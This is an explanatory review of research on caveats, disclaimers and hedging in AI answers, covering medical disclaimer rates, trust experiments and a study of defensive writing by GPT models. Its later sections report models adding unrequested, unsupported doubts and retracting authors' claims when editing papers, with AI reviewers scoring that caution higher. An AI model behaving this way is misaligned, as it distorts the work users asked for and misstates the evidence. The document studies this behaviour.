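Readers who believe that a writer adds caveats selectively also learn something when a caveat is missing. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this with fake news warnings in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showing 24 headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" under six of the 12 false headlines.

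The warning lowered the average accuracy rating of the false headlines that had it from 0.220 to 0.187, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average rating of headlines without a warning rose, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These increases were only about a third as large as the drop. Of the people who answered a follow-up question, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified the headlines without warnings.

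A second experiment, with 1,568 people who used social media, used more prominent warnings. The researchers stamped "FALSE" in red on 12 of 16 false headlines and asked people which of the 32 headlines they would consider sharing. The proportion of false headlines that people would consider sharing fell from 29.8% to 16.1% for those with the stamp, but rose to 36.2% for those without it.

Those people were reasoning sensibly, because 16 of the 20 headlines without a stamp (80%) were true. Their inference was wrong only for the four false headlines that had no stamp. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the true headlines. That left four true and four false headlines without a stamp, so a missing stamp no longer indicated anything about accuracy. The implied truth effect disappeared, and people in this group were slightly less willing to share headlines without a stamp than they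 would have been with no stamps at all.

A model that adds caveats to some weak claims but misses others could mislead readers in the same way, especially if its caveats are usually accurate. The "TRUE" stamps suggest that the model could avoid this by also saying when the evidence is strong. Cochrane's falls review does this by grading its best-supported findings as well as its doubtful ones, so readers don't have to guess what a missing warning means.

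### How often models add medical disclaimers

Standard disclaimers are the easiest of these routine qualifications to count. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), later published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou looked for statements that the model is not a doctor or is not qualified to give medical advice. In early 2025 they put 500 medical questions, based on what people search for online, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They asked each question three times.

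GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested, included disclaimers in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one.

The researchers also showed the models mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions, and report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure doesn't fit their breakdown by model. One of the four 2025 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, added disclaimers to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and more than a quarter of those about the other images. A simple average of the four models would be about 10%, which would make the decline smaller than reported.

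The models did not consistently add disclaimers more often when the danger to the patient was greater. GPT-3.5 Turbo added them to 80.7% of answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of answers about drug safety and interactions. But in answers about images, the models used them more often when the image showed a serious condition.

Other counts are much higher, largely because researchers define disclaimers differently. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, but Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They gave 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers advised the patient to see a professional, at least if the symptoms continued or got worse.

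Their figures show that a patient who reads "see a doctor" learns very little about how urgent the problem is. Advice to see a professional, without an "if it gets worse", appeared in 156 of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions (97.5%) and in 617 of the 748 answers to less urgent ones (82.5%), a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Advice to go urgently, such as "go to the emergency department", was much more informative. It appeared in 5% of answers to questions that the raters thought patients could initially handle with online advice and in 33% of answers to the rest, a ratio of almost 7.

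More recent publications don't agree on a single rate:

- *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (August 2026) found health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions about low back pain, but in only 28% when the question involved an image. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from 100% to zero, although each had only five image questions.
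- *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (June 2026) found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o added none to its answers about mammograms.
- *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* (2025) counted disclaimers and advice to see a professional together in answers about Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness. The rate ranged from 1.3% to 77.3%, depending on the model and the style of the prompt.

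*Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) used ten fictional eye emergencies to test whether disclaimers appear where the answers are worst, which the rates above don't show. Across the ten cases, DeepSeek R1's rate of potentially harmful answers had almost no linear correlation with its rate of disclaimers. Ten cases are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but a patient could not have relied on the disclaimer to spot a dangerous answer.

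Sharma and colleagues found that models better at interpreting the images used fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Because this correlation compares different models, it doesn't show that any model put its disclaimers on the answers it got wrong. Newer models may have been both more accurate and less inclined to add disclaimers.

### Whether disclaimers change trust or behaviour

In experiments, general notices about AI have had little effect on how much people believe the text that follows. *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (Henestrosa, 2025) includes three such experiments, carried out with Joachim Kimmerle. In the largest, 512 German-speaking adults read an article about social media and mental health that GPT-4 had written. Beforehand, they saw either no notice, a basic description of language models, or a description that added the models' strengths, their limitations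 or both. None of the notices changed how credible people found the article.

The notice about limitations slightly raised the author's credibility, to about 5.6 out of 7, from 5.2 among people who saw no notice. An earlier American experiment with 409 people found the reverse for an article supposedly written by an AI alone, with the author's credibility at 5.5 after a notice about limitations and 6.3 after a basic one. Any effect is probably small and dependent on the circumstances.

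Many people also failed to take in the notice. In the German experiment, 154 of the 665 people who had passed the other checks failed a quiz about the notice before reading the article, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. The remaining participants had paid more attention than most people, so a notice in an ordinary chatbot would probably have even less effect.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* that labeling messages as AI-generated left them just as persuasive. Caveats about a specific answer can be more useful, because they can show readers which answers to doubt.

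A disclaimer may still change what people do. Reis and colleagues cite an experiment by Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (2021), in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional. This needn't conflict with the German results, because someone can find an answer credible and still follow advice to check it with a doctor.

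*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small survey, suggests that disclaimers can backfire. It collected 378 ratings from 52 people, most of them highly educated, and reports that some saw an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One participant said the disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. That may well happen, but the survey is weak evidence for it. The disclaimer's position and prominence had no significant effect. Participants also rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, only slightly lower than the 3.40 for the highest-rated version, so it is doubtful that the question measured influence.

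### Disclaimers as safety information

The best argument for a medical disclaimer applies however strong the evidence is. Readers learn from "I am not a doctor" that no clinician has examined them or checked the answer. Sharma and colleagues argue that even a highly accurate model is no substitute for professional advice, and that without disclaimers people may overestimate its authority. Pat Pataranutaporn gave a similar warning in the Guardian, according to the MIT Media Lab. Sharma and colleagues also point out that no consistent, enforceable rule requires disclaimers, Morton reports in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*.

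One proposal is to include a disclaimer in every medical answer but adapt it to the seriousness of the case and the potential for harm. This combines a statement about the answer's source with a warning about a particular danger. The statement can stay the same in every answer, or appear once beside the chat window, because readers don't need it to tell one claim from another. The warning has to vary with the danger, as the advice to seek urgent care did in the study by Reis and colleagues.

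Safety advice can also be right when the danger is unlikely. Suppose that missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment. Advising an appointment is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an emergency is above about 2%, even though most people who follow the advice will turn out not to have needed it. Such advice has drawbacks, including the extra burden on health services that Reis and colleagues mention.

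The same reasoning can't justify a caveat about the evidence. If a model tells an older person, out of caution, that it is unclear whether exercise prevents falls, it misrepresents the research, and the person may decide that an exercise class isn't worth the trouble. The model can recommend talking to a doctor before starting and still say plainly that exercise reduces falls.

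## Experiments on belief in hedged model answers

Researchers have also varied how confident a model's answer sounds and measured how readers respond. Readers usually believe an answer less when it contains a hedge, which helps them only if the answer is wrong.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

A model gives each possible answer a probability, and the probability of the answer it picks is often a fair guide to whether that answer is correct. Users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information users get from the text. The 301 participants, all in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o had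 answered trivia questions.

The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own probabilities in two ways. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely the model's confidence and the reader's confidence match the model's actual accuracy. To measure it, they sorted answers into bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − share correct|

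The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the model's confidence and the reader's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve (AUC) measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination, as with the 100 health claims that all received a probability of 70%.

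In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. They were only slightly better than chance at spotting the wrong answers, while the models' own probabilities did much better:

| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers also overestimated how often the exam answers were right. For GPT-3.5, their estimates missed the actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average (a calibration error of about 0.29). People who thought they knew the subject did no better.

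Some of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Readers used to a chatbot that is usually right could reasonably have expected higher accuracy. The choice of questions wouldn't explain why readers had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

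### Longer explanations and matched wording

In the second experiment, with the other 179 people, the researchers told the models to say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. Readers' confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure", and also with length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones had 34. The briefest versions gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest versions.

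The researchers then simulated a model whose wording follows its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "not sure" on an answer to which the model had given a low probability. In this subset, both gaps were narrower for all three models.

Participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, though. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look up the correct one.

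Telling a model to sound unsure can also change the content of its answer. One question was what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity", but in the "not sure" version it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Some of the drop in readers' confidence may therefore have come from faulty reasoning in the answers rather than from the hedging.

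### "I'm not sure" and "It's unclear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. Most also saw answers, half of them wrong, based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. One group saw the answers without hedges. In a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In a third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's unclear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge. All participants could search the internet.

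| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Correct answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

Compared with unhedged answers, first-person hedges significantly reduced participants' agreement with the AI and increased their accuracy. The changes with impersonal hedges were smaller and not significant. Participants without the AI were the most accurate, which is unsurprising because the AI was no more accurate than chance.

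First-person hedges seem to have made people warier in general. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges. The first-person group was also the least willing to use the system again, at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for the group without hedges and 3.36 for the impersonal group.

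Participants also explained the two kinds of hedge differently. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often attributed it to conflicting sources or a difficult question (51.5%, against 41.3%). "It's unclear" can therefore mislead when the evidence is good and only the model is unsure. A few people gave other explanations, such as that the hedge was there to avoid liability.

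Microsoft now gives first-person hedges as an example in its design guidance. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

### When lower trust is an improvement

Because Kim and colleagues hedged answers at random, their results show what a hedge does to right and wrong answers separately. These are the percentages of participants' own answers that were correct:

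| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge cost people 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and gained them 8.4 when it was wrong. If p is the probability that the AI's answer is right, the expected change in the user's accuracy is

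8.4 × (1 − p) − 3.0 × p

First-person hedges added at random would raise users' accuracy overall if the model is right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, which lowered accuracy by 11.7 points when the answer was right and raised it by 15.2 when it was wrong, the limit is about 57%. If a model is right 90% of the time and hedges at random, users would lose about 2 points of accuracy on answers with first-person hedges and 9 on those with impersonal ones. Hedging only the doubtful answers would work better, if the model could identify them.

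The exact limits are uncertain because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions. They also depend on treating all mistakes as equally bad and on assuming that people would react the same way to a more accurate system. But they show why a fall in trust or agreement can't count as a success by itself. Half the answers in this experiment were wrong, so there was a lot to gain from making people doubt them.

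### Readers who moved away from the answer

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans to rate 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI response. The responses were hedged ("it might be"), plain, or emphatic ("undoubtedly"), and gave either a little supporting detail or a lot. The AI was always right about the facts, and on the opinions it was equally likely to agree or disagree with the participant.

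The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the AI's position:

belief shift = a × (rating after − rating before)

Here a is 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. The average shift was 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after plain ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Adding detail, such as sources and statistics, increased the shift by an estimated 3.7 points. Plain responses were also significantly more likely than hedged ones to make people change sides, but emphatic ones were not significantly more likely to.

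In 19.3% of all cases, people moved away from the AI's position. This happened after 22.7% of hedged responses, 17.6% of plain ones and 17.5% of emphatic ones, according to the counts that Wu and colleagues report. (Their text gives 45.1% for emphatic responses, which doesn't fit those counts.)

In about 10% of cases, participants misunderstood which side the AI was on, and three quarters of these people then moved away from its actual position. But misunderstandings were about as common with emphatic responses as with hedged ones, so they don't explain why hedged responses moved more people away from the AI's position.

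Many of these people may have become less sure of something they still believed. Suppose you are 95% sure that the 2016 Olympics were in Rio de Janeiro, and an AI you expect to know says "I believe it might be Rio". You might reasonably lower your estimate to 85%. Wu and colleagues would count this as moving away from the AI's position, although you both still say Rio. If the AI hedges despite having good evidence, your reasonable response makes your estimate less accurate.

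### Confidence labels

A chatbot could also show its confidence outside the text, for example with a label under the answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several such indicators with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, calculating acceleration or taking a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), links to sources, links with a sentence about how well the sources agreed, or no indicator.

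On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, even though one wrong answer gave five times the correct starting dose of the drug. Low-confidence markings did not affect ratings of wrong answers significantly more than ratings of right ones. The researchers had assigned the markings regardless of whether the answer was right, so any influence the markings had was as likely to mislead as to help.

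After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust. But people who had seen a high-confidence marking lost more trust on average than those who had seen a low-confidence one (0.57 points versus 0.41).

Some of the low-confidence wording was false. The acceleration question needs only Newton's second law, but the low-confidence answer included a warning that "there may be disagreement in the math world". A reader who rated a correct answer as less accurate because of this warning would have been responding to a dispute that didn't exist.

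Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users, who disagreed about what a confidence score means. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, so there was no need to check it again.

### Marking words or reasoning steps

A single uncertainty score can't show which part of a long answer is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 192 people answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each supporting or opposing argument, or a heatmap that coloured individual words by how uncertain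 the model was about them.

The heatmap of coloured words made people agree with the model more. The whole-answer score and the diagram did not increase agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. The diagram also led people to run fewer internet searches and check fewer links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, so the extra agreement in the heatmap group did not reflect better judgement.

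Perhaps people took the uncoloured words as confirmed, like the headlines without warnings in the experiments by Pennycook and colleagues. But the probability of a word is not the probability that a statement is true. A model can give a low probability to a word in a correct sentence because a synonym would fit equally well, or give a high probability to a false date.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of finer detail, because the word scores came from the model's probabilities, while the model generated the other scores as text, and each group saw a different kind of graphic. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that picks out the doubtful passages that most need attention, explains the concern and suggests what to do. In a test with 18 people, the tool made checking more efficient than confidence cues alone did.

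### Why the results differ

Some of the results conflict because the experiments compared different wordings. Steyvers and colleagues found that "sure" was more convincing than "somewhat sure", which is a hedge. Wu and colleagues got the largest shifts from their middle level of confidence, which had no hedges. Both results fit the idea that hedges reduce belief, while adding "undoubtedly" to a plain statement does little to increase it.

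The size of the effect also depends on what readers can do instead of accepting the answer. In a trivia task reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on answers that began "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. Those who didn't rely on an answer could check it themselves. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants agreed with more than 70% of hedged answers, but that figure includes people who checked the AI's answer and reached the same conclusion.

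The effects that Warren and colleagues found may be small partly because each person saw just one answer. Steyvers' participants saw dozens of answers, with all three levels of confidence, so they could notice the contrast.

Hedges and uncertainty displays can also have opposite effects on whether people check answers. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people searched the internet for 34.1% of answers with a first-person hedge and 23.0% of those without one. The argument diagram tested by Villavicencio and colleagues reduced searching. A detailed analysis of an answer may give the impression that someone has already checked it.

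### What the experiments measure

Agreement, trust and perceived accuracy are different. Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system but didn't significantly change how trustworthy they thought it was. A person can agree with an answer they found elsewhere, or distrust a chatbot while believing a particular claim it makes.

These measures also capture only a first reaction. Wu's participants gave their second rating straight after reading the response, so their results can't show whether a hedge still affects a belief weeks later. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes a longer process, in which someone takes a belief from an AI, acts on it and goes on holding it. It suggests that people are more likely to keep a belief unexamined if the system presents a settled conclusion and they accept it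 at face value. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test this.

None of the main outcomes measured how strong participants thought the evidence was. Warren and colleagues came closest by asking whether the chatbot gave enough information to assess its accuracy. Ratings did not differ significantly between high- and low-confidence markings (3.43 and 3.39 out of 5). Even a high rating would not necessarily mean that participants thought the evidence was strong, because an answer can give enough information to show that it is weak.

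The probability estimates that Steyvers and Wu collected measure belief in a claim more closely, but they don't show why people hold that belief. Someone who is 90% sure that exercise prevents falls may have inferred that there are many good trials, or may just trust the chatbot. To find out which, researchers would also have to ask participants about the evidence.

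## Doubts that models add without support

Researchers chose which answers to hedge in the experiments on belief, but models also add doubts of their own. A 2020 paper on communication between software agents reported that two variants of its method, ACML, beat the original and two rivals, and concluded that ACML "is a general model". When GPT-6-astra, an OpenAI model, revised the paragraph to hold up under peer review, it wrote that the findings "do not establish general applicability".

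The new sentence may well be right, but GPT-6-astra had seen only one paragraph of the paper, so it could not know what the rest established. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models add doubts like this, what prompts them to do so and whether the doubts are justified, in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*.

### Two writing tasks

The researchers took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that first appeared online before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so no chatbot had helped write them. Each paragraph compares its paper with earlier work, states the paper's contributions, analyses its results or discusses what they mean. The researchers tested twelve models: eight GPT versions, from GPT-4o to GPT-6-astra, and four from other developers.

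In the first task, a model received one paragraph and a sentence identifying which part of the paper it came from. The standard prompt was to revise the paragraph so that it would hold up under peer review.

In the second task, the model wrote new paragraphs from an evidence sheet that listed a paper's method, setup and reported results, including unfavourable ones, but not the authors' interpretations. This prompt mentioned a leading conference but not peer review. In both tasks, the authors' own paragraphs served as the comparison.

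### Counting ungrounded qualifications

Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, checked every sentence against the material the writer had, without knowing who the writer was. It counted three kinds of sentence as ungrounded qualifications:

- statements of what the results do not show, such as "these gains do not by themselves establish that…"
- limitations, alternative explanations or missing checks that the material does not mention
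- restrictions to "the evaluated settings" that do not name the settings

A limitation that the material did contain was not counted against the writer. The main measure is the rate per 100 words:

R_U = 100 × number of ungrounded qualifications / number of words

One such sentence in a 125-word paragraph gives a rate of 0.8.

For the rewriting task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash also listed the 482 claims in the original paragraphs and tracked each one. A rewrite softened a claim if it still asserted the claim but made it more tentative (for example, by changing "causes" to "may contribute to") or limited it to the tested settings. A rewrite retracted a claim if it denied the original version, by calling it false or unproven or by saying that it held only in a narrower form. The softening and retraction rates are the shares of all the claims that a model softened or retracted.

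Liao and colleagues tested the sentence coding by planting sentences of known types in the original paragraphs. The coder flagged 97% of the planted ungrounded qualifications and only 6% of the planted claims and genuine limitations. Retractions were harder to identify. In a sample of 762 tracked claims, the main coder found 11 retractions and two other models found 17 each. All three found the most in GPT-6-astra's rewrites.

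### Differences between models

These are the results for ten of the 12 models when the prompt asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review:

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.14 | 20% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
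| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

GPT-6-astra added about one ungrounded qualification every 106 words, compared with one every 2,500 words in the originals. About 70% of its additions were statements of what the results do not show. It was also the only model that retracted more than 1% of the original claims. Its additions were especially common in paragraphs that analyse results, and it retracted at least one claim in about 40% of those paragraphs.

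The gaps were smaller when the models wrote from evidence sheets. GPT-6-astra still had the highest rates in result analysis (0.52) and discussion (0.98), while no other model exceeded 0.22 in either. Missing results can't explain its rates, because the sheets listed every result. The authors' discussion paragraphs had a rate of 0.38, partly because the authors knew about limitations that weren't on the sheets.

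The comparison is not perfectly even because GPT-5.1 and later versions ran with high reasoning effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 ran without extended thinking. When Liao and colleagues turned on Claude's extended thinking in another experiment, its rate with a similar peer-review prompt was still 0.11, compared with 0.77 for GPT-6-astra.

The increase from one GPT version to the next suggests that something in OpenAI's training changed, but the researchers couldn't tell what. They saw only the models' outputs and couldn't compare two versions that differed in a single part of their training.

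### What the user asks for

GPT-6-astra doesn't add these doubts to everything it edits. When the researchers asked all 12 models only to polish the paragraphs, their rates ranged from 0.02 to 0.06, about the same as the original authors' 0.04. GPT-6-astra's rate was 0.03. Polishing a paper for submission to a leading conference didn't raise the rates.

The wording of the request had a large effect on what GPT-6-astra did with the authors' claims:

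| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |

One explanation is that the model adds qualifications to preempt criticism. Asking the model to address a reviewer's concerns had the strongest effect, and even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added qualifications. Asking for a paper that would be accepted had much less effect, although the stakes for the author are the same.

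But an imagined reviewer can't be the whole explanation. When the prompt asked for scientific accuracy and didn't mention reviewers, GPT-6-astra added 0.61 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, about 80% of its rate with the peer-review request. When asked to state claims as strongly as the evidence warrants, which could have led it to strengthen some of them, it still added 0.39. Both prompts said the paper was going to a leading conference, which may have suggested reviewers. But one of the polishing prompts also said this and had no such effect.

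Any request to check the claims therefore seems to be enough to make the model add doubts. The model has to judge whether the evidence supports a claim without seeing most of that evidence. It could leave the claim alone or say separately that it cannot check it, but GPT-6-astra often wrote its own lack of information into the paper as if it were a gap in the research.

The effect was larger in another experiment, in which each model listed a paragraph's weaknesses as a peer reviewer would, then revised the paragraph to address them. After one round, GPT-5.5 had retracted 10.8% of the original claims, GPT-5.6-sol 18.3% and GPT-6-astra 25.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 also added qualifications but retracted only 1.2%. One paper said its network "has better stability properties", and the revision said that the authors do not claim this. After three rounds, the paragraphs were two to three times their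 original length. Some added qualifications are to be expected, since the models had to answer criticism without being able to run new experiments. But the models wrote the criticism themselves, so it contained no new evidence.

### Checking the doubts against the full papers

A doubt may have no support in a single paragraph but still be right about the paper as a whole. To find out how often this happens, two PhD students read the full papers and independently judged rewrites from the prompt about a reviewer's concerns. They looked at 58 claims, and the coder had marked 46 of these as retracted by GPT-6-astra. The students didn't know which model or prompt had produced the rewrites.

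Both students found that the rewrite had changed 48 of the claims. They agreed that 28 of those changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. Whether a change was justified depended mostly on the original claim:

- All 20 changes to claims that both students considered overstated or contradicted were warranted.
- All four changes to claims that both considered supported were unnecessary.
- Of 15 changes to claims that explained or interpreted a result, both considered six warranted and four unnecessary.

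The students were stricter than the coder about what counts as a retraction. They agreed on only 18, and counting only those would reduce the share of claims retracted with this prompt from 9.5% to about 4%. Both students considered 13 of the 18 warranted and one unnecessary. None retracted a claim that both thought the paper supported.

In one warranted retraction, GPT-6-astra objected to a paper's explanation that a method scored better on some datasets because they were simpler. It said the comparisons did not separate text length from the texts' other characteristics, and the full paper didn't separate them either. In an unnecessary change, it cast doubt on a claim that summaries from the journal eLife simplify research more than other summaries do. The paper's readability scores supported the claim, but GPT-6-astra hadn't seen them.

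The added qualifications did worse. The students judged 60 of them, 36 by GPT-6-astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5:

| Judgement of both students | Number |
|---|---|
| Redundant: not wrong, but tells a careful reader nothing new | 36 |
| Warranted | 16 |
| Wrong | 3 |
| No agreement | 5 |

So more than a quarter of these "ungrounded" qualifications were useful once the students had the whole paper. R_U measures whether a writer had support for a doubt, not whether the doubt is correct. Deleting every sentence that counts towards R_U would therefore be a mistake.

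The redundant caveats often repeated a limit that the original paragraph had already stated. They can lead a reader to count the same weakness twice, as can the caveat about bias in the exercise trials.

These figures come from the prompt with the strongest effect and from 60 qualifications that the researchers chose to cover different types, so the shares may differ for an ordinary request. The researchers also tried having a language model check the claims against the evidence sheets. Two other PhD students reviewed a sample of its judgements. Both agreed with the model on nine of the 12 claims it had called supported, but on none of the 12 it had called overstated or contradicted. Liao and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions from the automated judgements.

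### AI reviewers and human readers

Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash then acted as peer reviewers and scored paragraphs from 1 to 10. They gave higher scores to rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns than to the same model's polished versions. The average overall score rose by 1.22 points for GPT-6-astra, 1.29 for GPT-5.5, 0.99 for GPT-5.6-sol and 0.69 for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6-astra's score for soundness rose by 1.84.

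The rewrites differed in more than their qualifications, so the researchers had Grok 4.7 delete only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 of them. The overall score fell by 0.82 points on average and soundness by 1.12. The more words Grok removed, the more the score fell, so some of the drop may come from lost content. But the overall score still fell by 0.41 in the third of paragraphs that lost the fewest words.

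The reviewers had a reason to reward caution. They had to judge whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph, and they couldn't see the rest of the paper. A claim supported in another section would look overstated to them, as it did to the model that wrote the rewrite. Complaints about excessive caution did rise from 0.05 to 0.26 per review for GPT-6-astra, but the rewrites that received them still scored higher on average than the polished versions.

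Four senior PhD students in computer science had a different reaction. They read polished and reviewer-oriented versions of 20 paragraphs by GPT-6-astra, and none of them saw both versions of the same paragraph.

| Rating of GPT-6-astra's rewrites | Polished | Addressing a reviewer's concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, Claude Sonnet 5 (1–10) | 5.35 | 6.96 |
| Clarity, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (1–10) | 7.64 | 8.47 |
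| Ease of reading, human readers (1–7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Effort to understand, human readers (1–7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| How certain the authors seem, human readers (1–5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |

The AI reviewers found the reviewer-oriented versions clearer, while the human readers found them harder to read. The human readers answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the extra qualifications didn't stop them from finding the basic information. The largest change relative to the scale was in how certain the authors seemed.

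The study had only four readers, so it can't show how researchers in general would react. Making a claim sound less certain is also an improvement if the claim was overstated, and the readers did not judge how strong the evidence was. Their disagreement with the AI reviewers still matters to anyone who uses model scores to choose between drafts or to train a model, because qualifications that help people little can raise those scores.

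### Later models

*A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (Chang, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released after the study, on a different task. The model expanded 25 short business drafts into "rigorous" reports of about 500 words for a supervisor. The prompt didn't mention reviewers or ask the model to check the claims.

The model added 59 defensive statements, more than two per report. One draft set a target of cutting average processing time from 14 days to five. The report added that delivering the technology "would not demonstrate that the project's objectives have been achieved", though nobody had suggested that it would.

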